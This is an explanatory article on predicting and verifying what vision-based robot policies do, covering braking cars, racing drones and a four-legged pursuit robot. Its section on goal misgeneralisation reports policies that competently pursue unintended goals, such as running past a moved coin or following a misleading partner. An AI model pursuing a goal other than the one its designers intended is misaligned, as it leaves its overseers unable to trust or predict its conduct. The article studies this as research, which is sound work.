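# Predicting and verifying what learned camera-based robot policies do during execution

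## How a camera-based robot policy works and what can be checked about it

A camera-based robot policy is a function that turns camera images into movement commands. In most current systems the function is a neural network, which engineers train instead of writing rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a computer runs the network in a simulator millions of times, scores the results, and adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Drones with policies trained this way have beaten champion human pilots in races. Because nobody wrote down what such a robot will do in a given situation, people who rely on it need other ways to predict and check its actions.

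### One round of the closed loop

Take a car that drives towards a stationary obstacle and must stop in time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, analyse a simulated car of this sort. Two numbers make up its *state*, the physical quantities that describe the situation: the distance to the obstacle, $d$, in metres, and the speed, $v$, in metres per second. Twenty times a second a front camera delivers an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A perception network estimates the distance from the image. The policy, a second network trained by reinforcement learning, converts that estimate and the car's true speed into a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1. The car then slows at $2.53 + 5.40u$ metres per second squared, so after one step of 0.05 seconds

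$$d_{\text{next}} = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v_{\text{next}} = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u).$$

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the obstacle, moving at 15 metres per second, and the command is 1, full braking. One step later it is 29.25 metres away and moving at 14.6 metres per second. The obstacle fills slightly more of the next image, the perception network produces a new estimate, and the policy computes a new command. This cycle, in which each command changes the next image, is called the *closed loop*.

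With these constants, the car needs about 14 metres to stop from 15 metres per second under full braking, and about 44 metres if the command stays at 0. Whether it collides when starting from 30 metres away therefore depends on the policy's commands. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If the perception network overestimates the distance, the policy brakes late, so the car is closer and faster than it should be when the next image is taken, and every later command starts from that worse state.

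Akinwande and colleagues write one step of any such system as

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \big(F(s_t) + B\,\pi(h(s_t, \xi_t)) + \varepsilon_t\big)\,\delta.$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $F$ is the motion that would occur without a command, $B$ describes how the command affects the motion, $\varepsilon_t$ is a disturbance and $\delta$ is the length of a step. The policy $\pi$ includes the perception network. The sensor $h$ produces the image, or *observation*, from the state and $\xi_t$, which represents everything that changes the image without changing the state, such as lighting and weather. The car may brake differently at noon than at dusk, even at the same distance and speed, because the images differ.

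To check the car, we need to define which states it must avoid and which it should reach. The *failure set* contains the states the robot must never enter, which for the car are those with $d \le 0$. The *goal set* contains the states it should reach, here those with $v \le 0$. The *reach-avoid requirement* is that from every permitted start, under every disturbance and condition in the model, the robot enters the goal set within a time limit and never enters the failure set. The car's limit is 238 steps, just under 12 seconds. Some checks require only that the robot avoid the failure set. In another benchmark from the same paper, an aircraft taxiing down a runway has to stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 16 seconds and has no goal to reach. For many robots, avoidance alone would be a weak requirement, since a drone could meet it by never taking off.

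### What a single image leaves out

A still picture can show how far away an obstacle is, but not how fast the car is approaching it. The braking policy avoids this problem because it receives the speed separately. Most robots have only *partial observation*, meaning that the image does not determine the state. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) describes the general remedy, which is to let the policy act on a belief, a probability distribution over possible states that the robot updates from past observations and commands. In practice, the policy usually acts instead on a short list of numbers computed from the sensor readings.

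Drone racing shows how a short memory can limit a policy. In *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2024), the policy received the current image and its own last three commands. Its success rate fell drastically when no racing gate was visible for several frames. In *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025), two points on the track looked identical to the camera but required different flight paths, so the network carries a running memory and also receives a list of the upcoming gates. Such a policy can give different commands for the same image depending on what came before, so tests that present images one at a time will miss part of its behaviour.

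### Two routes from image to command

Designers can split the work into stages or train one network to do most of it. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged system for a drone that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. A first network marks the pixels that belong to gates. A detector finds the gates' corners, and geometry converts the corners into the drone's position and orientation. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that blends predicted motion with measurements, combines this result with readings from the motion sensors. The policy, a network with three layers of 64 neurons, then uses the filter's estimate to send commands to the motors 500 times a second.

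The drone systems of Geles and colleagues and of Verraest and colleagues do not explicitly estimate position. People call such systems end-to-end, but both use a separate network to reduce the camera image to a mask of gate pixels before it reaches the policy. That network can fail independently of the policy. Verraest and colleagues had to cover part of their test hall because the network kept mistaking it for a gate.

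| System | What the policy receives | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car in Akinwande and colleagues | Distance estimated from the image; true speed | Braking command |
| Drone of Bahnam and colleagues | State estimate from the Kalman filter | Four motor commands |
| Drone of Verraest and colleagues | 64 × 64 gate mask, rotation rates, propeller speeds, upcoming gates | Four motor commands |
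| Drone of Geles and colleagues | 84 × 84 gate mask, last three commands | Total thrust and rotation rates |

The staged design is easier to diagnose because an engineer can compare each intermediate result with the real world. Bahnam and colleagues used the estimated position to project the known gates into the camera image, then measured how well the projections overlapped with the gates in the image. They also traced both crashes of their competition-winning network to an accelerometer that had hit its 16 g limit and corrupted the state estimate.

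Verraest and colleagues trained their drone's world model, a network that predicts what the drone will observe next, to also output the drone's position, speed and camera angle. In simulation, its position estimates typically varied by 10 to 15 centimetres around the true position. But the policy acts on the world model's internal numbers, not on these estimates, so accurate estimates do not establish which information the policy uses.

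### Training by reward, and the move to a real robot

In reinforcement learning the designer defines a *reward*, a number computed at every step. The algorithm looks for a policy that maximises the expected sum $J = \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\big]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Geles and colleagues give their drone 0.5 points for each metre of progress towards the next gate, a small amount for pointing the camera at it, and up to 1 point for passing through its centre. They subtract a little for large or abrupt commands and 4 points for a crash.

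A crash cancels the reward for eight metres of progress, and the crashed drone also loses any reward it could have collected later. Training therefore discourages the drone from entering the failure set but does not rule it out. Verraest and colleagues dropped the crash penalty because it hindered learning and ending the simulated flight worked as well. The reward formula is only a partial guide to what the robot will do. In their design, any path to the next gate earns the same progress reward, and the drone learned to keep its camera on the gates although nothing rewarded it for doing so.

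Training of this kind takes a great many attempts. Geles and colleagues used 400 million simulated steps, which took about a day of computing. Even then, a version that learned from images alone completed no runs on any of three tracks. The successful version was trained with a second network, the critic, which received the simulator's exact state and estimated how promising each situation was. The critic is not used after training, so the policy flies without that information.

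Simulation is a practical place to train a policy that may crash millions of times while learning, but the policy then has to work on a real robot that differs from the simulated one. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between simulation and reality the *reality gap*. For example, real lenses flare, motors respond late, and battery voltage drops under load. They distinguish this from the *performance gap*, $|J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}|$, which is the difference between the rewards one policy collects in simulation and in reality. Training can also widen the performance gap by itself, since a policy may score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors.

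*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review of the field, groups the remedies into randomisation, grounding and adaptation during deployment. Randomisation varies the simulator's physics and images so that the policy has to work under a range of conditions. Bahnam and colleagues varied most of their drone's physical parameters by 40 per cent or more in training. Grounding means fitting the simulator to the real machine. The review describes a four-legged robot for which randomised physics was not enough until engineers grounded the simulator by improving its simulated motors. Verraest and colleagues' drone adapted in flight when a failing battery cut its top motor speed by about 30 per cent, beyond the range used in training. The network changed the flight path in response, and the drone finished its laps. The same system crashed in one of six flights on a larger track, on a drone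 whose camera was mounted at angles outside the training range. So a policy can work outside its training range, but coping with one such departure is poor evidence that it will cope with another.

### Why known weights do not give the path

A checker may want to predict the robot's next command, its path, the outcome, or its response to an opponent it has not met. The next command is by far the easiest to predict. If the policy is deterministic, a checker who has the weights, the current image and the contents of any memory can compute the command by running the network. Verraest and colleagues trained a policy that draws its commands at random from a distribution, then switched the randomness off for flight. Many newer robot arms still draw commands at random when they run. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a dissertation mainly about arms that learned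 from human demonstrations, notes that the actions such policies draw can vary greatly from one time step to the next.

Predicting the path requires predicting the images the camera will record along it. The physics of the braking car can be written in one line, but the sensor $h$ has no formula. Anyone with the weights can compute the network's response to a given image, but not the image that will arrive 22 metres from the obstacle in evening light. A smaller network does not help with this. The drone policy of Bahnam and colleagues is tiny by current standards, but its inputs still depend on what a camera records at up to 100 kilometres an hour.

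Feedback adds a separate difficulty because it can compound errors. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) treats a deterministic policy and its environment as one function $f$ that turns each state into the next, $s_{k+1} = f(s_k)$. Applying $f$ repeatedly gives the path, so any error in the starting state passes through $f$ at every step. This has little effect on the car as long as the command does not change. Under full braking from 15 metres per second, an error of 0.1 metres per second in the speed moves the stopping point by about 19 centimetres. In some other systems, such errors grow exponentially.

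Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on simulated bodies whose policies received the exact state, with no camera and no randomness. They changed the torso angle of a walking figure by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps the walks had clearly diverged. The standard measure of this sensitivity is the largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$, the long-run average rate at which two paths that start almost together move apart:

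$$\Delta_t \approx \Delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}.$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the tiny gap between the paths at the start, and $\Delta_t$ is the gap after $t$ steps, while it is still small. If $\lambda$ is positive, the gap grows exponentially. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes $1/\lambda$ as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately extends that horizon by only about $2.3/\lambda$ steps.

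Some learned policies do not behave like this. In simple tasks that reward holding a fixed position, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three training methods that Young and Pugeault tested produced paths that converged again after a disturbance. In a follow-up paper, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) attribute part of the problem to the reward. The usual reward for a walking humanoid covers only the height, angle and speed of the torso, which leaves the limbs free to drift. When they continued training with a reward for staying close to one good reference path, the exponent for that task fell from 0.19 to 0.003, which makes the horizon more than fifty times longer, with no loss in walking performance. With a second training algorithm the gains were smaller, and on one walking task there were none. They also warn that the method may work less well where observations do not reveal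 the full state, as is normal for a robot with a camera.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains how errors compound in a policy that learns by imitation. The policy trains on situations that a human expert visited, so a small mistake takes the robot somewhere the expert never went, and the unfamiliar image there causes a larger mistake. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) states formally that the error along the robot's own path can be exponentially larger than the error on the expert's examples. A low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a policy will drive or fly well. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the policy practises in situations that its own mistakes create. But once the policy is good, it rarely makes those mistakes and can unlearn how to recover from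 them. Geles and colleagues countered this by starting simulated flights from randomly disturbed positions and speeds.

### Outcomes and opponents

A policy's outcome can be predictable even when its exact motion is not. In one of the 2024 experiments, a policy kept a pole balanced on a cart while the motion stayed chaotic and never settled, but remained within a region of high reward. In other cases, small differences at the start can change the outcome. The walking figure's policy did well on average, but some starts led to far lower total reward than others that were nearly identical.

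A simulator can accurately predict how fast a robot will usually be and still miss the rare errors that make it crash. Bahnam and colleagues flew each of their race drone's networks 100 times in a randomised simulator and compared the results with real flights. The average simulated completion times closely matched the real ones. The simulated crash rates were less informative, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors that vision introduced into the drone's estimate of its own position.

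Other agents complicate all of these predictions. In a four-drone race, the same drone flew into another team's drone because no part of its system could detect other drones. The design made that failure foreseeable. An opponent that reacts is harder to account for, because its position and speed become part of the state and its policy becomes part of the closed-loop equation. When a four-legged robot pursues an evader, the next state also depends on the evader's policy, which the checker may not know, and the evader gains by doing something the pursuer has not seen before.

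### Three kinds of assurance

Evidence that a robot meets the reach-avoid requirement comes in three forms, which people easily confuse. The simplest is observed success, such as the braking car stopping in time in all of 100 test drives. The second is a probability bound, which uses assumptions to extend such a result to future drives. If the test drives were independent and future drives resemble them, 100 successes without a failure support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the car collides in fewer than about 3 per cent of cases. Some runtime monitors, programs that watch a robot in operation and warn of failure, come with bounds of the same type.

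The published drone results are mostly of the first form and cover few flights. Geles and colleagues report six real runs, all successful, which by the same calculation excludes only failure rates above 39 per cent. Verraest and colleagues report 75 laps without a crash on their small tracks, but those laps come from 15 flights. The count also leaves out a flight that ended early because the software failed to register a passed gate, after which they changed the threshold. The most reliable network of Bahnam and colleagues completed 88.4 per cent of 43 flights, and they attribute most of the mishaps to development or hardware problems. Whether to count such flights depends on whether one is judging the network or the whole robot.

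The third form, proof, covers every case in a mathematical model, including untested ones. Akinwande and colleagues divided the car's starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. In the greyscale version, they proved that the car stops in time from every state in 6,536 cells and found at least one collision in each of the other 3,464. Most of those collisions have little to do with the policy, because the car's braking constants imply that nearly a third of the starting states are too fast and too close for even immediate full braking to prevent a collision. In the colour version, they proved 4,677 cells safe, found collisions in 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved, nearly all of which had not yet been analysed.

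These proofs require a formula for the images. The real camera has none, so the researchers replaced it with a learned image generator, called a camera surrogate. The guarantee holds for the car with the generator, and no theorem extends it to the car with the real camera. In the colour version, only the height of the sun varied between images of the same state. The proof doesn't cover fog or a dirty lens, so evidence about those has to come from trials with a camera.

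## Observing how a pursuit policy behaves outside simulation

We have no formula for the camera images that a robot sees as it chases people, or for how those people behave, so we can't prove much about such robots and have to learn about them from simulation and observation. *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* (Bajcsy, Loquercio and colleagues, 2023) describes a dog-sized, four-legged robot trained as a *pursuer*, the agent that tries to catch another. The *evader*, which tries to escape, was a person or a second robot that a person controlled remotely. The pursuer had one depth camera and the sensors in its own body. The researchers knew of no earlier four-legged robot that had interacted autonomously with a person or another robot in uncontrolled surroundings.

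### Training with information the robot will not have

Bajcsy and colleagues tried applying reinforcement learning directly to what the robot can sense, using position estimates of the kind the camera would provide, but the resulting policies never did better than random. They think this was because the policy had to work out where the evader was from noisy measurements, predict where it would go, and learn to steer there, all at the same time. Once they supplied the evader's future path, the same training algorithm easily handled the prediction and the steering.

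The researchers trained two policies, one after the other. The *teacher* learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator and received *privileged information*, meaning facts that the simulator contains but a real robot cannot measure. It received the evader's exact relative position and heading, and the path the evader would take over the next four seconds. An encoder network compressed this path into a latent of eight numbers, $z_t$, which they call the evader's intent. The teacher used these inputs to choose a forward speed and a turning rate five times a second, and a separate walking controller moved the legs.

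The *student* is the policy that runs on the real robot. A commercial object detector finds the evader in the camera image and reports its relative position. A Kalman filter smooths these reports into an estimate $\hat{x}_t$ with an uncertainty $\hat{\Sigma}_t$. A network with a memory then has to recover the eight numbers from the past alone:

$$z_t = E^*\big(x_{t:t+N}\big), \qquad \hat{z}_t = E\big(\hat{x}_{0:t},\ \hat{\Sigma}_{0:t},\ u_{0:t-1}\big).$$

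The teacher's encoder $E^*$ takes as input the evader's true path from now until $N$ steps ahead. The student's encoder $E$ takes every estimate and uncertainty so far, and the robot's own past commands $u$. The researchers trained the student to match both the teacher's eight numbers and the teacher's commands. They used DAgger, a method in which the student steers the simulated robot while the teacher supplies the command it would have given in each situation. Errors compound less this way than in ordinary imitation.

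The filter is deliberately crude: it assumes that the evader stands still between measurements, and it gets no measurements while the evader is out of view. With the published noise settings, its standard deviation for each position coordinate settles at 0.2 metres while the detector works, and grows to only about 0.5 metres after four seconds without a detection. By then an evader running at 2.5 metres per second could be 10 metres from where it was last detected. Bajcsy and colleagues found that the student learned to cope with these inaccuracies. But a supervisor who relies on the filter's log to judge where a hidden person might be will greatly underestimate the range of possible positions.

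Direct reinforcement learning failed for them, but Gonultas and Isler (2024) used it in *Learning to Play Pursuit-Evasion with Dynamic and Sensor Constraints* to train simulated cars with a limited view. They let the pursuer see in all directions at first and gradually narrowed its view to 90 degrees. They report that without this gradual narrowing, the pursuer may never come across the evader and so never learn anything.

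### What the reward pays for

The teacher's reward has two parts. At every step it is minus the squared distance between the robots, and a capture earns a bonus:

$$r_t = -\lVert x^{\text{e}}_t - x^{\text{p}}_t \rVert^2, \qquad r_T = \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}\big\{\lVert x^{\text{e}}_T - x^{\text{p}}_T \rVert^2 \le 0.8\big\}.$$

Here $x^{\text{e}}$ and $x^{\text{p}}$ are the positions of the evader and pursuer, $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, and the term in braces equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The pursuer captures the evader by getting within about 0.9 metres. Because the distance is squared, closing a gap from 6 metres to 5 reduces the penalty at every later step by 11 points, while closing it from 2 metres to 1 reduces it by only 3. Rushing at the evader therefore improves the reward most when the evader is far away.

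A robot that chases people in a park should reach the evader without hitting that person, a bystander or a tree, and then stop. The reward covers only reaching the evader and has no term for slowing down as the robot gets close. At 3 metres per second, its top speed in the simulator, the robot covers the last 0.9 metres in 0.3 seconds, hardly longer than a person's reaction time.

A penalty for hitting trees would not have fixed this. The policy trained on an endless flat plane containing only the two agents, so the penalty would never have applied. Even with trees in the simulator, the policy could not have learned to avoid them, because the detector gives it only the evader's position. The researchers list the missing obstacles as a limitation and expect that sensing them would make training much harder. Someone who checks only the reward formula would notice the missing penalty, but could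 easily miss that the simulator has no trees and that the policy cannot sense them.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, also call their task pursuit, but their reward creates nearly the opposite incentive at close range. It penalises the pursuer at a distance where the Berkeley policy receives a bonus. They trained two drones by self-play, in which each learns against the other. The pursuer gets more reward the closer it is to an evader in its view, but loses 100 points for every metre by which the gap falls below 1.2 metres. At 0.7 metres, it gains 5.3 points for closeness and loses 50. In real flights the drones stayed 2.3 metres apart on average.

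Training can also omit requirements that apply only after a run ends. The Berkeley policy's simulated chase ends at capture, so the policy never learned what to do afterwards. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a possible result in a fixed-wing drone that follows another aircraft with an onboard camera. In test flights against a virtual target, the drone flew through the target's position and then turned sharply to get it back into view. Its training runs had always ended when it reached the target. A designer who wants a pursuer to stop has to train it to stop or build a separate mechanism that stops it.

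### What the simulations established

Bajcsy and colleagues ran their simulated tests from 500 random starting positions. The evader started 2 to 6 metres from the robot, in any direction, and faced away from it.

To measure the value of the intent estimate, the researchers used a predictable evader that ran straight for a few seconds, turned, and ran straight again. Every policy in this comparison received the evader's exact position. A *reactive* policy, which received only the current position, trailed behind the evader. A *lookback* policy, which also had a memory of past positions, did better but still could not reliably predict where the evader was heading. The *lookahead* policy had the same memory network and, once trained, the same inputs as the lookback policy, but its training had included the evader's future path. It cut across the evader's weaving course, and training with the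 future path reduced the time to capture to about a quarter. It also learned ten times faster than the lookback policy.

The last two policies use the same sensors and the same intent network architecture, yet one heads the evader off much more effectively. The difference is in the weights, and someone judging such a robot can see it only by running the policies.

The researchers then varied the evader that the pursuer trained against. The random evader picked a new speed and turning rate every one to three seconds and ignored the pursuer. The learned evader had practised fleeing from an already trained pursuer. The game-theoretic evader followed the optimal strategy for a chase in which both sides always know each other's position.

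| Evader used in training | Student in simulation, compared with its teacher | Adaptation to an unfamiliar evader | Behaviour with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Smaller loss of performance | Capture frequency tripled in five minutes | Searched and headed the person off |
| Learned | Smaller loss of performance | Good at first, then slow to improve | Similar, with slightly better anticipation and faster reactions |
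| Game-theoretic | Poor | Did not adapt | Took long detours |

The strongest opponent produced the worst pursuer. Bajcsy and colleagues explain that the game-theoretic teacher relies on both sides having perfect information, and a student with a camera cannot reproduce behaviour that depends on it. They also found that this pursuer had become specialised, with capture times against the random evader, which does not try to escape, similar to those against the optimal one.

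The explanation is plausible, but the experiment has a confound. The game-theoretic teacher does not produce the eight intent numbers, so its student learned only from the teacher's commands. The other students also learned from the intent numbers, which had proved valuable as extra supervision. Some of the gap may come from this difference in supervision rather than from the opponent.

The adaptation test used the predictable, weaving evader, which none of these three pursuers had faced. The researchers recorded chases and retrained the students on them. For the random and learned versions, the teacher's encoder supplied the correct intent numbers afterward. The researchers concluded that experience with varied opponents helps quick adaptation more than experience with expert ones. But retraining gives the robot a new policy, so observations of the old policy are no longer direct evidence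 about the current one, even if the retraining took only five minutes.

### What happened outdoors

The project page for *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* has short captions describing field trials in a eucalyptus forest, on grass and on brick roads. When a person started outside the camera's view, the pursuing robot turned on the spot until it detected them, then galloped towards where they were going to be. The person then escaped by hiding outside the camera's field of view. When a remote-controlled robot tried to hide the same way, the pursuer turned and searched for it. A person who suddenly sped up and swerved did not escape. In one clip, the pursuer anticipated its opponent's movement but still failed to intercept it. When several people played tag with the pursuer, it quickly switched to whoever was in view.

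The policy trained against the game-theoretic evader searched inefficiently and took long detours to reach the person, much as the simulations had suggested. The pursuer's strategy was easier to see when it chased the other robot than when it chased a person. The researchers attribute this to how the evaders move. The simulated evader could only drive forward and turn, and a four-legged robot moves more like that than a person does. Better detection cannot explain the difference, because the detector made more mistakes with the robot, which it had to classify as an animal.

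All of this real-world evidence is qualitative. Bajcsy and colleagues do not report how many field trials they ran, how many ended in capture or how long the captures took, and the published clips are chosen episodes. The human evaders were also fairly easy opponents, since they dodged over short distances but did not plan ahead, which kept the chase within a limited area. The trials show that the robot can search for, anticipate and lose a person, but without counts no one can estimate how often it does each or calculate a bound on its failure rate.

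### What an observer could have predicted

How much of this behaviour could an observer have predicted if they had read the full description of the training before the first outdoor trial?

Observers could have learned from the reward that the robot would approach the evader quickly and that nothing had taught it to keep its distance. They could not have learned that it would search, because the reward has no term for looking around. The teacher never needed to search either, since it always knew where the evader was, but it often had to turn round because evaders started in every direction. The student probably learned by imitation to do the same when its estimate was uncertain. An observer who knew the training method might have guessed this.

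The switching between people was predictable from the sensors. The researchers assumed that only one evader would be present, so the software does not track each person's identity. A second person who walks into view can become the target, whatever the policy has learned.

The person who hid found a weakness that could be inferred from the robot's training opponents. The random evader did not react to the pursuer, the learned one practised against a teacher that could not lose sight of it, and the game-theoretic one was based on perfect information for both sides. None of the three could gain anything by leaving the camera's view. A careful reader could therefore have predicted that hiding would be a good tactic against this robot, but not whether it would work on a given occasion.

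Despite its name, the intent estimate would have helped least, because it describes the evader's next few seconds, not the robot's plans. Its eight numbers have no assigned meanings, so a supervisor could not read "turning left" from them. They are also a poor guide to unfamiliar behaviour, since training matched them only to the movements of simulated evaders.

Other systems have learned tactics that are harder to derive from their rewards. The evader that Gonultas and Isler trained in simulation was rewarded, in effect, for staying away from the pursuer and not getting caught. It learned to hide near the corners of the arena, which sometimes left it trapped there even when it was much more agile than the pursuer. van Hamersveld and colleagues noticed that their drone kept swinging its rudder from side to side, both in simulation and in flight. They fed the policy false distances and found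 that the size of the swing depended on the reported distance to the target, not the true one. They tested several possible reasons for the swinging and could confirm none, but the reported distance is enough to predict roughly how strongly the rudder will swing.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

A robot that does the wrong thing well is usually harder to notice than one that fails because it is clumsy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied cases in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and it differs from a *capability failure*, in which the policy no longer does anything sensible.

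The standard example is a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the policy still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so nothing had favoured the intended goal. In a maze, a policy trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

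Langosco and colleagues define the phenomenon by comparing two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a policy takes. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of that path if the policy is pursuing some reward, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. Let $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ be its probability under an arbitrary policy with no particular aim. A policy misgeneralises its goal if, in the new environment, it earns little of the intended reward and yet, on average,

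$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

The policy appears to pursue a goal other than the one its designer intended. People can calculate these probabilities only in very small worlds, so in practice they make this judgement by watching what the policy does.

The failure can occur even when the designer's reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a simulated agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and collected large penalties, doing worse than if it had stood still. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure and did much less harm.

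More varied training helps if it varies the right thing. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, whereas the many other differences between levels had not helped. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that ordinary domain randomisation, which most robot training relies on, still produced the failure in simple grid worlds. Methods that concentrate training on the environments where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result were more robust, though not immune. A drone trained with randomised masses and motor delays may therefore still have learned the wrong target.

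All of these results come from simulation. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* called the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weak and found no case of real-world harm. It also noted that in realistic settings a wrong goal may often look like incompetence. Some relevant cases have since appeared in physical robots, mostly arms that learned by imitation.

The clearest example comes from *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which a two-armed robot packed groceries by following written instructions phrased like speech. A policy trained on ordinary demonstrations was told to pack a stuffed yak into the large box, but in 11 of 20 trials it packed a bag of chips instead. It handled the bag without trouble, so its skills were intact. The researchers then let the policy practise and retrained it on its own successes, but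 its overall success rate stayed at 20 per cent. When told to pack the hand soap, the practised policy knocked it over or dropped it in 12 of 20 trials, and in 6 of those it then packed some gum that wasn't in the instructions. A second policy was trained on demonstrations in which one person repeatedly disrupted the scene while another continued the task. It packed an unrequested item in 3 of 20 trials before practice and in none afterwards.

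Agia describes a borderline case in which a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf. In most of its demonstrations with a white background, the book was pulled horizontally. When tested against a white background, the arm often pulled horizontally even when another book was lying on top, and that book fell. Rebalancing the training data raised the success rate from 44 to 84 per cent. The arm went for the right book but pulled it the wrong way, so this is a learned shortcut rather than a wrong goal.

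The nearest physical example of pursuit is a flight by van Hamersveld and colleagues. In the first of six attempts with a real target aircraft, the detector locked on to a bird or some other aircraft, which the operators mistook for the target. The drone chased it normally. Six seconds in, the drone had gone 3.7 seconds without a detection and was still flying normally on the filter's estimates. The log of estimated distance looked much like the logs of two successful attempts. A supervisor could not have told from the drone's behaviour or that log that the target was wrong.

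The drone followed the wrong thing because its detector was at fault; the policy did what it had learned to do with the position it received. Judged only from outside, this fits goal misgeneralisation, because the drone competently pursued the wrong target. The Berkeley robot likewise switched between people because its software does not track identity. Neither case shows that a pursuit policy trained by reinforcement learning had itself learned a wrong target, and better training of the policy would not help in either case.

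The Berkeley training used one evader in an empty world, so "catch this evader" and "catch whatever the detector reports" earned the same reward. To find out which of these a robot has learned, a tester has to separate things that always occurred together in training, for instance by bringing in a second person while the first stands still.

### What recent pursuit systems could sense

Papers on learned pursuit often report a "real-world" test, but the conditions of these tests are very different, most importantly in how the robot gets its opponent's position. In a *motion-capture* arena, cameras on the walls track markers on each vehicle and supply its position almost perfectly. Flying a policy there tests it with real motors and real air, but not with the errors of its own vision.

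Gonultas and Isler's small cars are an early example. The cars had a limited view in simulation, but the researchers dropped this limit in the physical test because the area was too small for it to matter, and gave the pursuer full information from motion capture. They present two sample chases against a car driven by a person. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a physical drone only for the pursuer, which flew using motion capture in an arena of 8 by 8 by 5 metres. The evader was simulated on a ground computer, which avoids collisions but also removes any difficulty in seeing the opponent.

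Tang and colleagues flew two real drones, each running its policy on board. The drones relied on motion capture, and software imitated a limited view by hiding the opponent's position whenever it was outside a 60-degree cone. Over ten flights, the pursuer had the evader within this cone and within 3 metres for 64.1 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent in matching simulations. The simulations predicted this average well but considerably understated how much a single flight could differ from it. The standard deviation between runs was 16.4 percentage points in flight and only 5.6 in simulation, even though the flights averaged about 88 seconds and the simulations lasted at most 16, and longer runs would normally even out some of the variation.

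In *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics*, Anoruo, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested their policy only in simulation. They gave it just the direction to the target, because an ordinary camera does not measure distance, but they took that direction from the simulator rather than from images. The policy succeeded less often as the target flew faster, and the results do not show how much further its success rate would fall with a detector that makes mistakes.

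| System | How the pursuer learned where its opponent was | Physical test | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajcsy and colleagues, legged robot | Onboard camera, detector and filter | Chases with people and a remote-controlled robot | Descriptions and video clips |
| Gonultas and Isler, small cars | Motion capture | Chase of a car driven by a person | Two sample paths |
| *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, drone | Position of a simulated evader | One real drone | Flight logs with successful catches |
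| Tang and colleagues, two drones | Motion capture with an imitated view limit | Ten flights | No crashes; evader in view 64.1 per cent of the time |
| Anoruo and colleagues, drone | Direction supplied by the simulator | None | Success falls as target speed rises |
| van Hamersveld and colleagues, fixed-wing drone | Onboard camera, detector and filter | Six attempts with a real aircraft | Three counted as successful |

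Only two of these systems found a physical opponent with their own cameras, and their results are the hardest to measure. Pilots ended van Hamersveld and colleagues' three successful flights early to prevent a collision. The target's flight log was corrupted, so the researchers had to estimate the distances from video. The aircraft were about 3, 6 and 8 metres apart in the frames they used, and came somewhat closer afterwards. In simulation, an attempt counted as successful only within 3 metres. Counting these flights as successes therefore depends partly on human judgement of what would have happened next.

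Outdoor trials without an opponent have a similar difficulty. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone of more than 7 kilograms that avoided obstacles using onboard vision. Its policy was trained entirely in simulation, on a drone a tenth of the weight. One plotted flight path appears to pass through the obstacles because the drone's estimate of its own position was wrong. The drone did not hit them. A tester who has only the robot's record cannot tell a near miss from a collision, so outdoor trials need an independent measurement of the positions of the robot and the obstacles.

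Motion capture can independently record both vehicles' paths, and it may be best used only for that, without feeding data to the policy. None of the pursuit tests in the table combined such a record with an onboard camera and a real opponent. Tang and colleagues name onboard vision as a next step. So far, the published numbers come from pursuers that were given the opponent's position, while the evidence for camera-based pursuers consists of anecdotes and a handful of attempts.

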